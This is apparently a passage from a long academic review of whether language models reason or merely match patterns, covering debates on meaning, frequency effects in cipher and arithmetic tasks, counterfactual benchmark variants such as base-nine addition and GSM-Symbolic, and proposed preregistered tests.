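Researchers can test parts of the accountability view by checking whether a model withdraws a claim when they show it a counterexample, or sticks to a correct claim when a user merely keeps complaining. But even if a model does both perfectly, a defender of the view can say that it bears no responsibility because nobody can punish it. The claim is then about status, like the claim that two people are married, which one checks in the register because watching the couple wouldn't settle it. Similarly, a company could accept legal liability for everything its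 chatbot writes without changing the output.

The view also has difficulty with a castaway who works out how to build a raft. She is surely reasoning, although nobody holds her to account. A defender can say that she learned to reason among people who did. But a language model learned from the writing of such people, and the defender would have to explain why learning from their writing doesn't count.

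### Can text teach meaning?

Language-technology researchers are divided over Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half thought a model trained only on text could gain some real understanding of language.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that critics treat understanding as one thing when it is several. Someone struggling with a stack of heavy boxes might shout "Door!" A bystander who points at the door and says "Yes, it is" knows the word and the object but has missed the request. Another who takes the boxes has misread the request but met the need. A text-only model may know how to use the word, but Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that no amount of text will enable it to open the door.

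They also object to testing understanding by whether a system recognises intents. By that standard, a scripted program that books restaurant tables and sorts replies into a few types of intent would understand more than a language model that nearly matches people at reading comprehension. Bender and Koller could say that such sorting hardly counts as recognising an intent, but they would then need to say how much more is required.

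Sahlgren and Carlsson ask for ways to verify or falsify both positions, which is unusual in this debate. They expect that people will find it easiest to describe sufficiently complex systems as understanding, and that asking whether such systems "really" understand will then be redundant. This conclusion falls short of their own standard, because people would also find it easiest to describe Block's table as understanding.

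Piantadosi and Hill (2022) instead question the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, they argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People learn what a prime number is through words such as "divide" and "whole", without ever seeing one. Text could teach a model relations of this kind. They conclude that one can tell whether a model has meanings only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design, training data or training objective. This position can be tested, because researchers might examine the states and find that they don't stand in the right relations.

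Reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out, may also need less than Bender and Koller suppose. People who never met the nineteenth-century mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still talk about him, because they learned his name from a community whose use of it goes back to people who did. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the text a model learns from has the same kind of history, which may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. If monkeys at typewriters had produced the same training text by accident, a model trained on it would behave identically, but on this view its words would presumably refer to nothing. Behaviour therefore could not settle this argument either, even though it favours the models.

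Some experiments bear on the dispute. If the relations among words resemble the relations among things, a program should be able to match words to pictures with little or no labelling. Bender and Koller thought this was hopeless for a model trained on text and, separately, on photographs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several attempts. Aho and co-workers started a program with about 21 words already linked to images and asked it to pair two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time, and about 90% with 83 known links, where guessing would give 50%. Schnaus and co-workers used no links. They aligned the internal geometry of a vision model with that of a language model, and matched pictures to the right one of ten categories 51.1% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

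These scores are far from showing an ability to count jumping dogs, and the second experiment relied on a fixed list of ten categories. But the scores indicate that unconnected text and pictures contain some information about which words go with which things. Ramidi and Scharp caution that the shared geometry may come from the methods researchers use to represent the data, or arise because humans on Earth produced all of it.

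A mathematical result supports the sceptical side. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues study a learner that sees assertions, such as a line of code requiring two expressions to be equal, but never sees what the expressions stand for. They ask whether it could build representations that match if and only if the meanings match. It can if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 2" does. If values depend on context, as the value of a variable *x* does, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it however long it ran.

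The theorem is about exact success in formal languages, for a learner whose only clues are assertions. It leaves open how close an imperfect learner could get, and Merrill and colleagues discuss how natural language differs from their model. A chatbot that interpreted 99% of sentences correctly would not contradict the theorem, so nobody can use it to predict a lower score.

### Simulated reasoning

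Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that a model is reasoning when it imitates someone thinking aloud and then corrects itself. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children learn to reason by copying others before they grasp any principles, and adults often rely on rules of thumb they could not justify. Kempt and Lavie admit that the model's reasoning is brittle, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

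Searle argued in 1980 that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. The analogy works less well for reasoning, because a simulated calculation still gives the sum. Searle would say that the "4" on the screen means four only to the person reading it, which may be true, but the problem has still been solved.

Block's table is a better objection. It too would solve problems and tell the judge new things, so if reasoning is purely behaviour, the table reasons. Kempt and Lavie could exclude it by saying that the capacity belongs to the programmers, but then somebody has to examine how a system gets its answers before calling them reasoned. They cite a 2024 study by Pfau and co-workers that gives a reason to do so. In it, a model did as well with meaningless filler in place of its written steps, but failed with neither. On that task, at least,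 the model did not need the content of the steps that made it look like a reasoner.

### When a definition becomes a forecast

A definition does not have to rule out any possible observation. If a tax office defines a small business as one with fewer than fifty employees, no survey of businesses can prove the definition wrong, though people may object that the cutoff is badly chosen. People can object to definitions of understanding in the same way, and someone who wants to know whom to blame for bad advice may find the accountability view very useful.

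Someone who defines understanding so that no behaviour could settle whether a model has it can't predict the model's failures from that definition alone. They must also assume that the task requires understanding in that sense, as with Bender and Koller's examples of bears and sums. Searle and Block both describe systems that do everything right without understanding, so someone persuaded by the Chinese Room argument has no reason to expect the room to give bad answers.

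Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests why Bender and Koller's forecast about arithmetic failed. Early astronomers could see the lights in the sky but not touch them, and for centuries they predicted how the lights moved with wrong theories. Progress came from combining observations with a preference for simple theories. A learner with the same preference might find the rules of addition in text, since the rules are much simpler than an endless list of sums. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller did not allow enough for such built-in preferences.

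Lenci (2023) also makes a forecast in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*. He shows ChatGPT correctly inferring who is richer than whom, but argues that such systems lack key inferential skills and are unlikely to gain them without "structured knowledge" and the ability to use it. This forecast, at least, could turn out to be wrong. But he was considering what models learn from predicting text, not from later fine-tuning. Manheim points out that models now do contest mathematics at an expert level, but it is unclear whether this refutes Lenci, because reasoning models get much of their skill from further training. A clearer forecast would specify which inferences a model trained only to predict text will get wrong, and how often.

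## Predicting failures from the statistics of training text

Internet text contains some tasks, numbers and sentences thousands of times and others hardly ever. If a language model mostly reproduces patterns from that text, its mistakes should cluster on the rare cases, even when one simple rule covers both rare and common ones. A model that has learned the rule should do about equally well on both. This is the most testable form of the pattern-matching claim, because researchers can count how often something occurs in web text and use the counts to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

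### A shift of thirteen and a shift of two

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words. They expected unlikely inputs to hurt performance too, but less. They then tested these predictions on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models.

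McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding a message means counting back the same number of places, so anyone who can undo a shift of 3 can undo a shift of 2. But when McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, they found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common of the 25 possible shifts. Forum users hide puzzle answers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar did, and a shift of 1 is the obvious first illustration.

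GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each given 100 ordinary news sentences encoded with each letter shift, along with the shift used and one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with rot-13 (a shift of 13) and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with rot-13 and none with any other shift.

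One result did not fit the prediction, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mixture of documents from C4. Outsiders can't check this auxiliary assumption because OpenAI has not published the text.

The other tasks showed similar gaps. GPT-4 formed an acronym from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, and from the second letters 3% of the time. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, a third of the time, but never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending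 order (82%) and descending order (80%), which are mentioned about equally often in C4. This suggests that the gap in sorting words isn't simply due to backwards sorting being harder.

McCoy and colleagues limit their claim to "for LLMs, X is harder than Y" and reject "LLMs can't do X". Asking the models to write out their steps improved their decoding of shift ciphers, but they still did better on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 than on neighbouring shifts.

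### Why a likely answer wins

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The cipher was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the answer.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output for a given input:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

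The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the output is as a piece of text. One experiment used ordinary sentences with a single word changed to make them odd, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word of that sentence as "own".

In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". A program that decodes rot-13 perfectly assigns zero probability to "own" being encoded as "bjy", so it doesn't matter how much more common "own" is. Suppose a less accurate program treats "bjy" as 45 times more likely if the original word was "owl" than if it was "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" at the end of that sentence, the program will favour "own" by about 22 to 1. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates these factors separately, only that its behaviour should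 look as if it did.

With unfamiliar ciphers, the second factor almost entirely determines the output. When asked to decode a rot-10 sentence about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The explanation also implies that the effect should shrink as a model gets better at the cipher, and disappear if the model masters it completely.

### Common numbers and rare facts

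Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, had already found a similar effect in arithmetic. They compared GPT-style models' accuracy on sums and unit conversions with how often the numbers appeared in the Pile, the searchable text collection the models were trained on. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth.

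Common numbers also tend to be small or round, so some of that gap may come from easier sums. McCoy and colleagues controlled for size in a counting task. They chose numbers up to 100 that occur at least twice as often as their close neighbours and compared each with the neighbours on both sides, which kept the average size the same. Models counted lists much more accurately when the right answer was the more common number. For example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

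Frequency also matters for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention the people or things in both a question and its answer, and found that models did better when there were more such documents. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rare facts competitively, but found that letting a model consult retrieved documents reduced the problem.

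More recent studies of models with known training text have similar results. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that the model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. The gap was much smaller when a relevant text was supplied with the question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with public training data, through six stages of training and found that the link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appeared early and grew stronger. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare knowledge.

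These results help people decide when to trust a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about reasoning. No rule leads from a person's name to a birthday, so even an excellent reasoner would not know the date without having seen it. A frequency effect is evidence against rule use only in tasks that have a rule to apply, such as sums and ciphers.

### Answers or procedures

Researchers can also examine which training documents a model's answer depends on, rather than counting words. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. From 2.5 billion tokens of the models' training text, they identified the documents that most influenced the answers to factual questions and to three simple kinds of mathematical problem.

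The models drew on a mostly separate set of documents for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents often showed how to get a solution, using a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach was "unlike retrieval" and closer to a general strategy built from worked examples.

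Their sample was small. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many as the sample contained, so documents containing the answers could easily lie outside it. But the factual questions were tested against the same sample and gave a different pattern, which a shortage of documents alone would not explain. An experiment in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that procedures carry over. Models trained first on abstract, rule-governed data did better in later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics.

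GPT-4 may have learned a table of 26 letter substitutions for each common shift, rather than a general method of counting back. That would explain how a model that can learn a procedure from examples could decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2. Such tables would work on new sentences, so they would be more than stored answers, but they would be useless for shifts that had no table. Ruis and colleagues showed that influence is shared within one kind of problem, which leaves open how broad a "kind" is for the model.

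### Reasoning models and after

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was a very likely sentence and 47% when it was very unlikely.

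The effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared in o1, which scored about the same on both versions of five pairs of common and rare tasks, including the two kinds of acronym and the two ways of sorting words. Many of these scores were close to 100%, so the tests might have been too easy to show a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of them harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so that the first letter did not determine the order. For ciphers, they compared rot-13 with rot-12 on less likely sentences. o1 did better on the common version in both harder tests.

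OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. The model formed first-letter acronyms with 100% accuracy and second-letter ones with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used far more on the rarer of two ciphers. The lengths were almost identical for the other three pairs of tasks, so rarer tasks did not consistently take more tokens.

The length of a chain of thought is an ambiguous measure. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini-3, a Google model, wrote longer chains for questions on which people's answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. A long chain may mean only that a question is hard, for whatever reason.

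Researchers could avoid accepting a failed prediction by making the test harder until a gap appears. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues wrote that any setting with the predicted difference would support their claim, even if models scored perfectly elsewhere. On that reading, only equal scores well below 100% would count against the claim, and its defenders could always look for a harder test. In the o1 study, though, the harder tests could have shown equal scores and did not, so this revision meets Lakatos's standard better than most. In a future version, forecasters would need to say in advance how hard a test may become before they give up the prediction.

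Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used shift ciphers to test GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. When it wrote out the letters one by one, it decoded all the English texts with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. With made-up words, it decoded 28%, 40% and 32% at the same shifts. Musawi and Lu attribute both the decline on English texts and the lower scores on made-up words to memorised training text. The decline could also occur because larger shifts take more counting. A bias towards likely answers explains the lower scores on made-up words at least as well, because favouring plausible English doesn't help a model decode nonsense. Each score is based on only 25 texts, so the differences among the three scores for made-up words could easily be chance.

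Completely new tasks can still be hard for later models. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether models could continue strings from randomly generated, simple artificial languages. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did worse than a program that only counted which symbol tended to follow the previous three. The models almost certainly hadn't seen these languages in training. But the test doesn't include a common version of the same task for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

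Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small open models which shift had produced a string of random letters. No answer was better than another, but each model favoured some shifts, and these differed between models. The experiment shows that small models have built-in preferences, but not that these preferences match how often each shift appears in the training text.

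The effect of rare tasks on accuracy shrank sharply between GPT-4 and o1, though some of it showed up in response length instead. The effect of unlikely answers remained substantial. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since the o1 preview, and it is an open question whether either effect persists in the best models of 2026. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a system run code as a remedy, but this would not affect a forecast about a model without tools.

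### What a frequency effect shows

Frequency affects people too. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins found that people do better on a kind of problem they have practised than on a similar new one. People also correct unlikely sentences without being asked. In a 2013 study by Gibson and colleagues, participants who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter got the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect frequency to affect people less than models on tasks like ciphers, but they did not test any people and say that a strong claim about the difference would need that comparison.

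A system that shows a frequency effect may still be using a rule, since someone who knows a rule may also slip more often on unfamiliar cases. A more useful test would compare the patterns of errors that each mechanism would produce.

Before looking at the results, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) predicted in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* how different kinds of system would perform on shift ciphers. A system that applies the rule exactly should score 100% on every shift. One that occasionally slips should do worse as the number of steps grows. If it moves through the alphabet in the shorter direction, a shift of n takes n or 26 − n steps, whichever is smaller. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, accuracy on a seven-letter word would be 93% at a shift of 1, 40% at 13 and 93% at 25. A system that recalls ciphers from its training text should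 do best at 13, and a system drawn to likely text should do better on real words than on nonsense.

They gave GPT-4 seven-letter words, ranging from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", and had it write out the decoding one letter at a time. Its results combined three of these patterns. Accuracy generally fell towards the middle of the range of shifts and rose again near 25, but it also jumped at 13. With rot-13 it decoded 70 of 100 common words and 26 of 100 nonsense strings, compared with 53 and 8 for rot-4. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, models from Anthropic and Meta, showed similar trends.

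The written steps and the final answer often disagreed. With rot-4, GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly for 21 of the 100 nonsense strings, but gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21. With common words, the letters contained a mistake in 74 cases, but the final answer was still right in 34 of them. The written steps seem to have been one of several influences on GPT-4's final answer. It still needed them, because its score fell to roughly the level without any steps when the researchers had it write asterisks in place of the letters.

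GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the researchers rewrote the same problem as sequences of numbers. It could do the necessary arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that its performance reflects "both memorization and a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". On this task, the evidence contradicts both the claim that GPT-4 only recalled patterns and the claim that it simply followed the rule.

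### A test with the predictions fixed first

The jump at 13 is the main evidence for recall in that experiment, but it may have a second cause. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters in the wrong direction. This mistake doesn't affect the answer in rot-13, because shifting a letter 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result. Rot-13 could therefore be easier than rot-12 even for a model that had never seen either.

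A scrambled alphabet would separate the two causes. The tester prints a new order of the 26 letters in the prompt, say beginning Q, D, M, and asks the model to shift letters along that order. Rot-13 still forgives a mistake in direction, but no web forum uses this alphabet, so the model has nothing to recall. For comparison, the tester prints the ordinary alphabet in the same way. The four accounts then predict different results:

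| What the model does | Rot-13 against rot-12, ordinary alphabet | Rot-13 against rot-12, scrambled alphabet | Common words against nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule exactly | Equal, near 100% | Equal, near 100% | Equal |
| Applies the rule with slips | Small gap | Same small gap | Equal |
| Recalls ciphers from training | Rot-13 far ahead | Both near zero | Common words ahead |
| Applies the rule with slips, drawn to likely text | Small gap | Same small gap | Common words ahead |

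A critic could predict, before anyone runs the test, that the model's accuracy advantage on rot-13 over rot-12 will be at least ten percentage points larger in the ordinary alphabet than in the scrambled one. With 2,000 messages in each of the four conditions, the standard error of that comparison is about two points, so chance is unlikely to hide or produce an effect of that size. The tester switches off tools and fixes the number of tokens the model may write. To avoid perfect scores, the tester lengthens the messages until the model decodes between 20% and 80% of the rot-12 ones. If the model still decodes 95% of them at a length agreed beforehand, the critic accepts that the effect on accuracy has disappeared. A group of people should take the same test with pencil and paper.

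With an open model, the tester can check what the training text contains. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) took token frequencies from a searchable index of OLMo's training text. The same index could help count how often each shift occurs.

Retraining would be even more decisive. Researchers could train two copies of a small model, one on the original text and one on the same text with every rot-13 passage re-encoded as rot-8 and the instructions changed to match. If frequency causes the jump, it should move from 13 to 8 in the second copy. If it stays at 13, the cause is the arithmetic of the cipher.

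## Experiments that change familiar problems

GPT-4's failure on the rarer cipher was informative because a program that can shift letters back by three places can also shift them back by two. Researchers have used the same design on tasks from chess to school arithmetic. They pick a task that models do well, keep the steps needed to solve it, change something that a model relying on memorisation would depend on, and measure how far the score falls.

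In one riddle, Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and the question is how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. A tester can rename Alice, change the numbers, or mention that one of the sisters is tall without changing how to work out the answer. Someone who understood why the answer is three should do about as well on the new versions, while someone who had only learned the answer "three" would go wrong once the number of sisters changed.

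### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks and gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The simplest task was adding a pair of two-digit numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 37 is 62. Base nine has no digit 9, so the method children learn at school still works, but a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Here 5 + 7 makes one nine and three units, so one writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63.

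Wu and colleagues predicted that a model with a general method would score about the same in base ten and base nine, while a model whose method only suits ordinary arithmetic would do worse in base nine. They gave each model 1,000 sums in each base and told it to think step by step. GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% to 9.8%, and Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%.

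To check whether the models had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked them which number comes next in base nine, where 20 follows 18. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its drop in accuracy. Claude answered 47.5% correctly, which makes its score on the sums much harder to interpret.

The choice of sums also matters, because a sum that needs no carry in base nine has the same answer in base ten. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base nine need no carry, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would still score about 25%. Claude's score of 0.9% suggests that the test contained few such sums.

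GPT-4 did better in bases that people use more. When it was not told to think step by step, it scored 82.3% in base eight and 63.0% in base sixteen, both familiar to programmers. It scored 23.4% in base nine and 38.4% in base eleven, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. McCoy and colleagues found a similar advantage for common ciphers.

Wu and colleagues then put worked examples in the prompt. With sixteen of them, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base nine and 99.9% in base ten, which narrowed the gap from about 60 percentage points to under 12. The examples didn't change the model's parameters, so GPT-4 could follow the base-nine procedure far more often than its first score suggested, even if it seldom did so without help. The improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the rest of the gap.

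GPT-4 did not have a perfect general method for base-ten addition either. If it made a mistake in about one column in a hundred, it would get 98% of two-digit sums and 96% of four-digit sums right. It scored 83.4% on four-digit sums in base ten and 14.6% in base nine. Its accuracy fell more slowly in base ten as the numbers got longer, which could result from either recall or a well-practised method. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline as a sign of memorisation, because recalling an answer doesn't get much harder for longer numbers. A model that makes fewer mistakes per column would also decline more slowly.

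Some other tasks gave even clearer results. Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with the normal arrangement and 53.6% with the altered one, where guessing would give 50%. It correctly answered every check question about where the pieces now stood, but apparently could not use that information. Wu and colleagues also invented a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

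An unfamiliar version of a problem is not always harder. PaLM-2 placed objects on a map correctly 84% of the time with the usual directions and 95% of the time with north and south swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some plotting software has its vertical axis upside down. On most tasks, models that did well on the normal version also tended to do well on the altered one. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

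The researchers did not test people. They conjecture that people can handle the new conditions given enough time, which is plausible, but a shopkeeper adding up bills in base nine would surely make more mistakes on her first day. They also could not guarantee that the two versions were equally hard, since sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average and base eleven has an extra digit to learn. Someone needs to measure how far people's scores fall on the same questions to say how much of the models' drop comes from unfamiliarity.

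### New numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple, made much smaller changes to problems from GSM8K. This popular set has more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Models may have seen the questions and answers in training because they are public. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

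For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of that model's scores on the new tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that some of the original questions may have been in the training data. Models scored higher with new names than with new numbers. Some models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, did almost as well on the new questions as on the original ones.

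Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that a model's score varied a lot from test to test. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They say they would not expect so much variation from a pupil who really understood the maths. But chance alone produces a lot of it. If a pupil has an 80% chance of getting each question right, her best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions could easily be 18 points apart. The spread is therefore weak evidence about understanding, and a consistent fall in the average would be better.

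The figure of 21 out of 25 models is also less decisive than it sounds, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do worse on the new ones for that reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers in a similar range.

They then made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a harder version, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. A third version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the hour costs $18. All the models did worse as the problems got longer, and their accuracy fell faster with each addition.

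Mirzadeh and colleagues say this fits the idea that models match patterns. Any solver who sometimes slips will do worse on longer problems, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The acceleration is more interesting because, with a constant chance of error at each step, each extra step should lower the score by slightly less than the one before. But, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, not every added clause adds just one step. The discount, for instance, requires the solver to compare the bill with $10 and then multiply.

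### Five small kiwis

The most damaging change was to add a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks like this in the questions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even the reasoning model o1-preview did significantly worse.

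Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models turn phrases into operations because similar phrases called for those operations in training. For example, they found that models often multiplied when a problem included the word "discount", whatever the context. Another explanation is that school problems rarely mention anything irrelevant, so a solver may assume that Oliver throws the small kiwis away. Children may well make the same mistake, but the experiment didn't compare models with people.

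This alternative predicts that a model will improve once it has been shown that some remarks are irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to testing this by showing models eight worked solutions to other questions, each of which ignored an irrelevant remark. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another trial, they gave the models eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant remark. The models in their main comparison still did poorly, although some models that were worse at ordinary school problems did much better. A misunderstanding about the kind of test therefore seems an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.

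Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they count a model's sensitivity to new numbers as evidence that it is not reasoning this way. By the same standard, GPT-4o's negligible drop in accuracy should count as evidence in its favour. The kiwi problems support their hypothesis better, because even the strongest models they tested lost accuracy on them. Among the earlier work they cite is a 2024 paper by Nezhurina and co-workers with "complete reasoning breakdown" on simple tasks in its title. Errors on a simple question show that a model is unreliable, but a complete breakdown would mean that it did no better than guessing on every version of the question.

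### How large a drop each account predicts

The table compares GPT-4's addition scores from Wu and colleagues with the scores that three simple accounts would predict for a model that gets 98% of two-digit sums right in base ten. The predictions assume that every base-nine sum includes a carry.

| What the model does | Base nine, no examples | Base nine, sixteen worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a general rule with rare slips | About 98% | About 98% |
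| Only recalls base-ten sums | About 0% | About 0% |
| Has a practised base-ten method and a shaky general one | Somewhere between | Much higher than without examples |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | 38.6% | 88.4% |

The account with two methods fits GPT-4 best, but it is also the vaguest. Its prediction of "somewhere between" allows nearly every possible score, and the account was easy to write once the results were known. A supporter could make it easier to refute by predicting, before anyone runs the test, how much sixteen worked examples will improve the model's addition in base thirteen.

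A lower score on an altered problem shows that a model's accuracy depends on something that should not matter to a perfect reasoner, such as how often people use base nine. It does not show that the model never reasons, because a reasoner can be out of practice or misread a question. To support that conclusion, the score would have to stay at the level of guessing even when the model had clear instructions, worked examples and enough room to write. GPT-4's chess result came close to guessing, but Wu and colleagues reported the effect of sixteen worked examples only for addition.

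A small drop doesn't prove that a model reasons, either. Wu and colleagues changed words in logic problems to make the premises false, and they describe a shortcut that a model could take. If "dogs" became "headphones", the model could change the word back and recall the original answer. The same could happen in a block-stacking puzzle if the tester renamed "pick up" as "attack" but kept the rules. A model might get every answer right by translating the names back instead of working from the rules as written.

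Altered problems can also demand a skill that the original did not. Suppose a test says that "abc" becomes "abd" and asks what "ijk" becomes. Most people would answer "ijl". The tester then prints the alphabet in a new order and asks the question again. The solver now has to find each letter in the list and count along it, so a model that loses count will fail even if it understands the analogy. If counting errors explain the failure, the model's score should recover when it can run a program to do the counting. If the score stays low, anyone defending the model needs another explanation.

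Some accounts of what happens inside a model don't predict how far its scores should drop when a familiar problem is changed. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models generate text from learned associations, without explicit logical rules. In their view, an instruction to think step by step merely prompts a model to imitate the way people set out their reasoning. They accept that models are often nearly as good as people at choosing the better explanation of a story. Learned associations could be so narrow that they only cover sums in base ten, or broad enough to cover carrying in any base. Floridi and colleagues would need to specify how broad they are before a score in base nine could count for or against their account.

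### Which gaps have closed

A gap may narrow or close in later models, but if researchers stop measuring it, nobody learns whether the models improved.

By 2024, changing the names and numbers in school problems barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy, although it still noticeably lowered the accuracy of several smaller models. Adding irrelevant remarks still lowered accuracy in 2024, and in Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, newer models lost more accuracy than older ones on problems like the one about kiwis.

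In base nine, GPT-4's gap narrowed when its prompt included worked examples. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later tested more recent models on Wu and colleagues' number-base problems. When the models had to work out the outcome under the changed conditions, GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4 and Llama 4 Scout scored 52.4.

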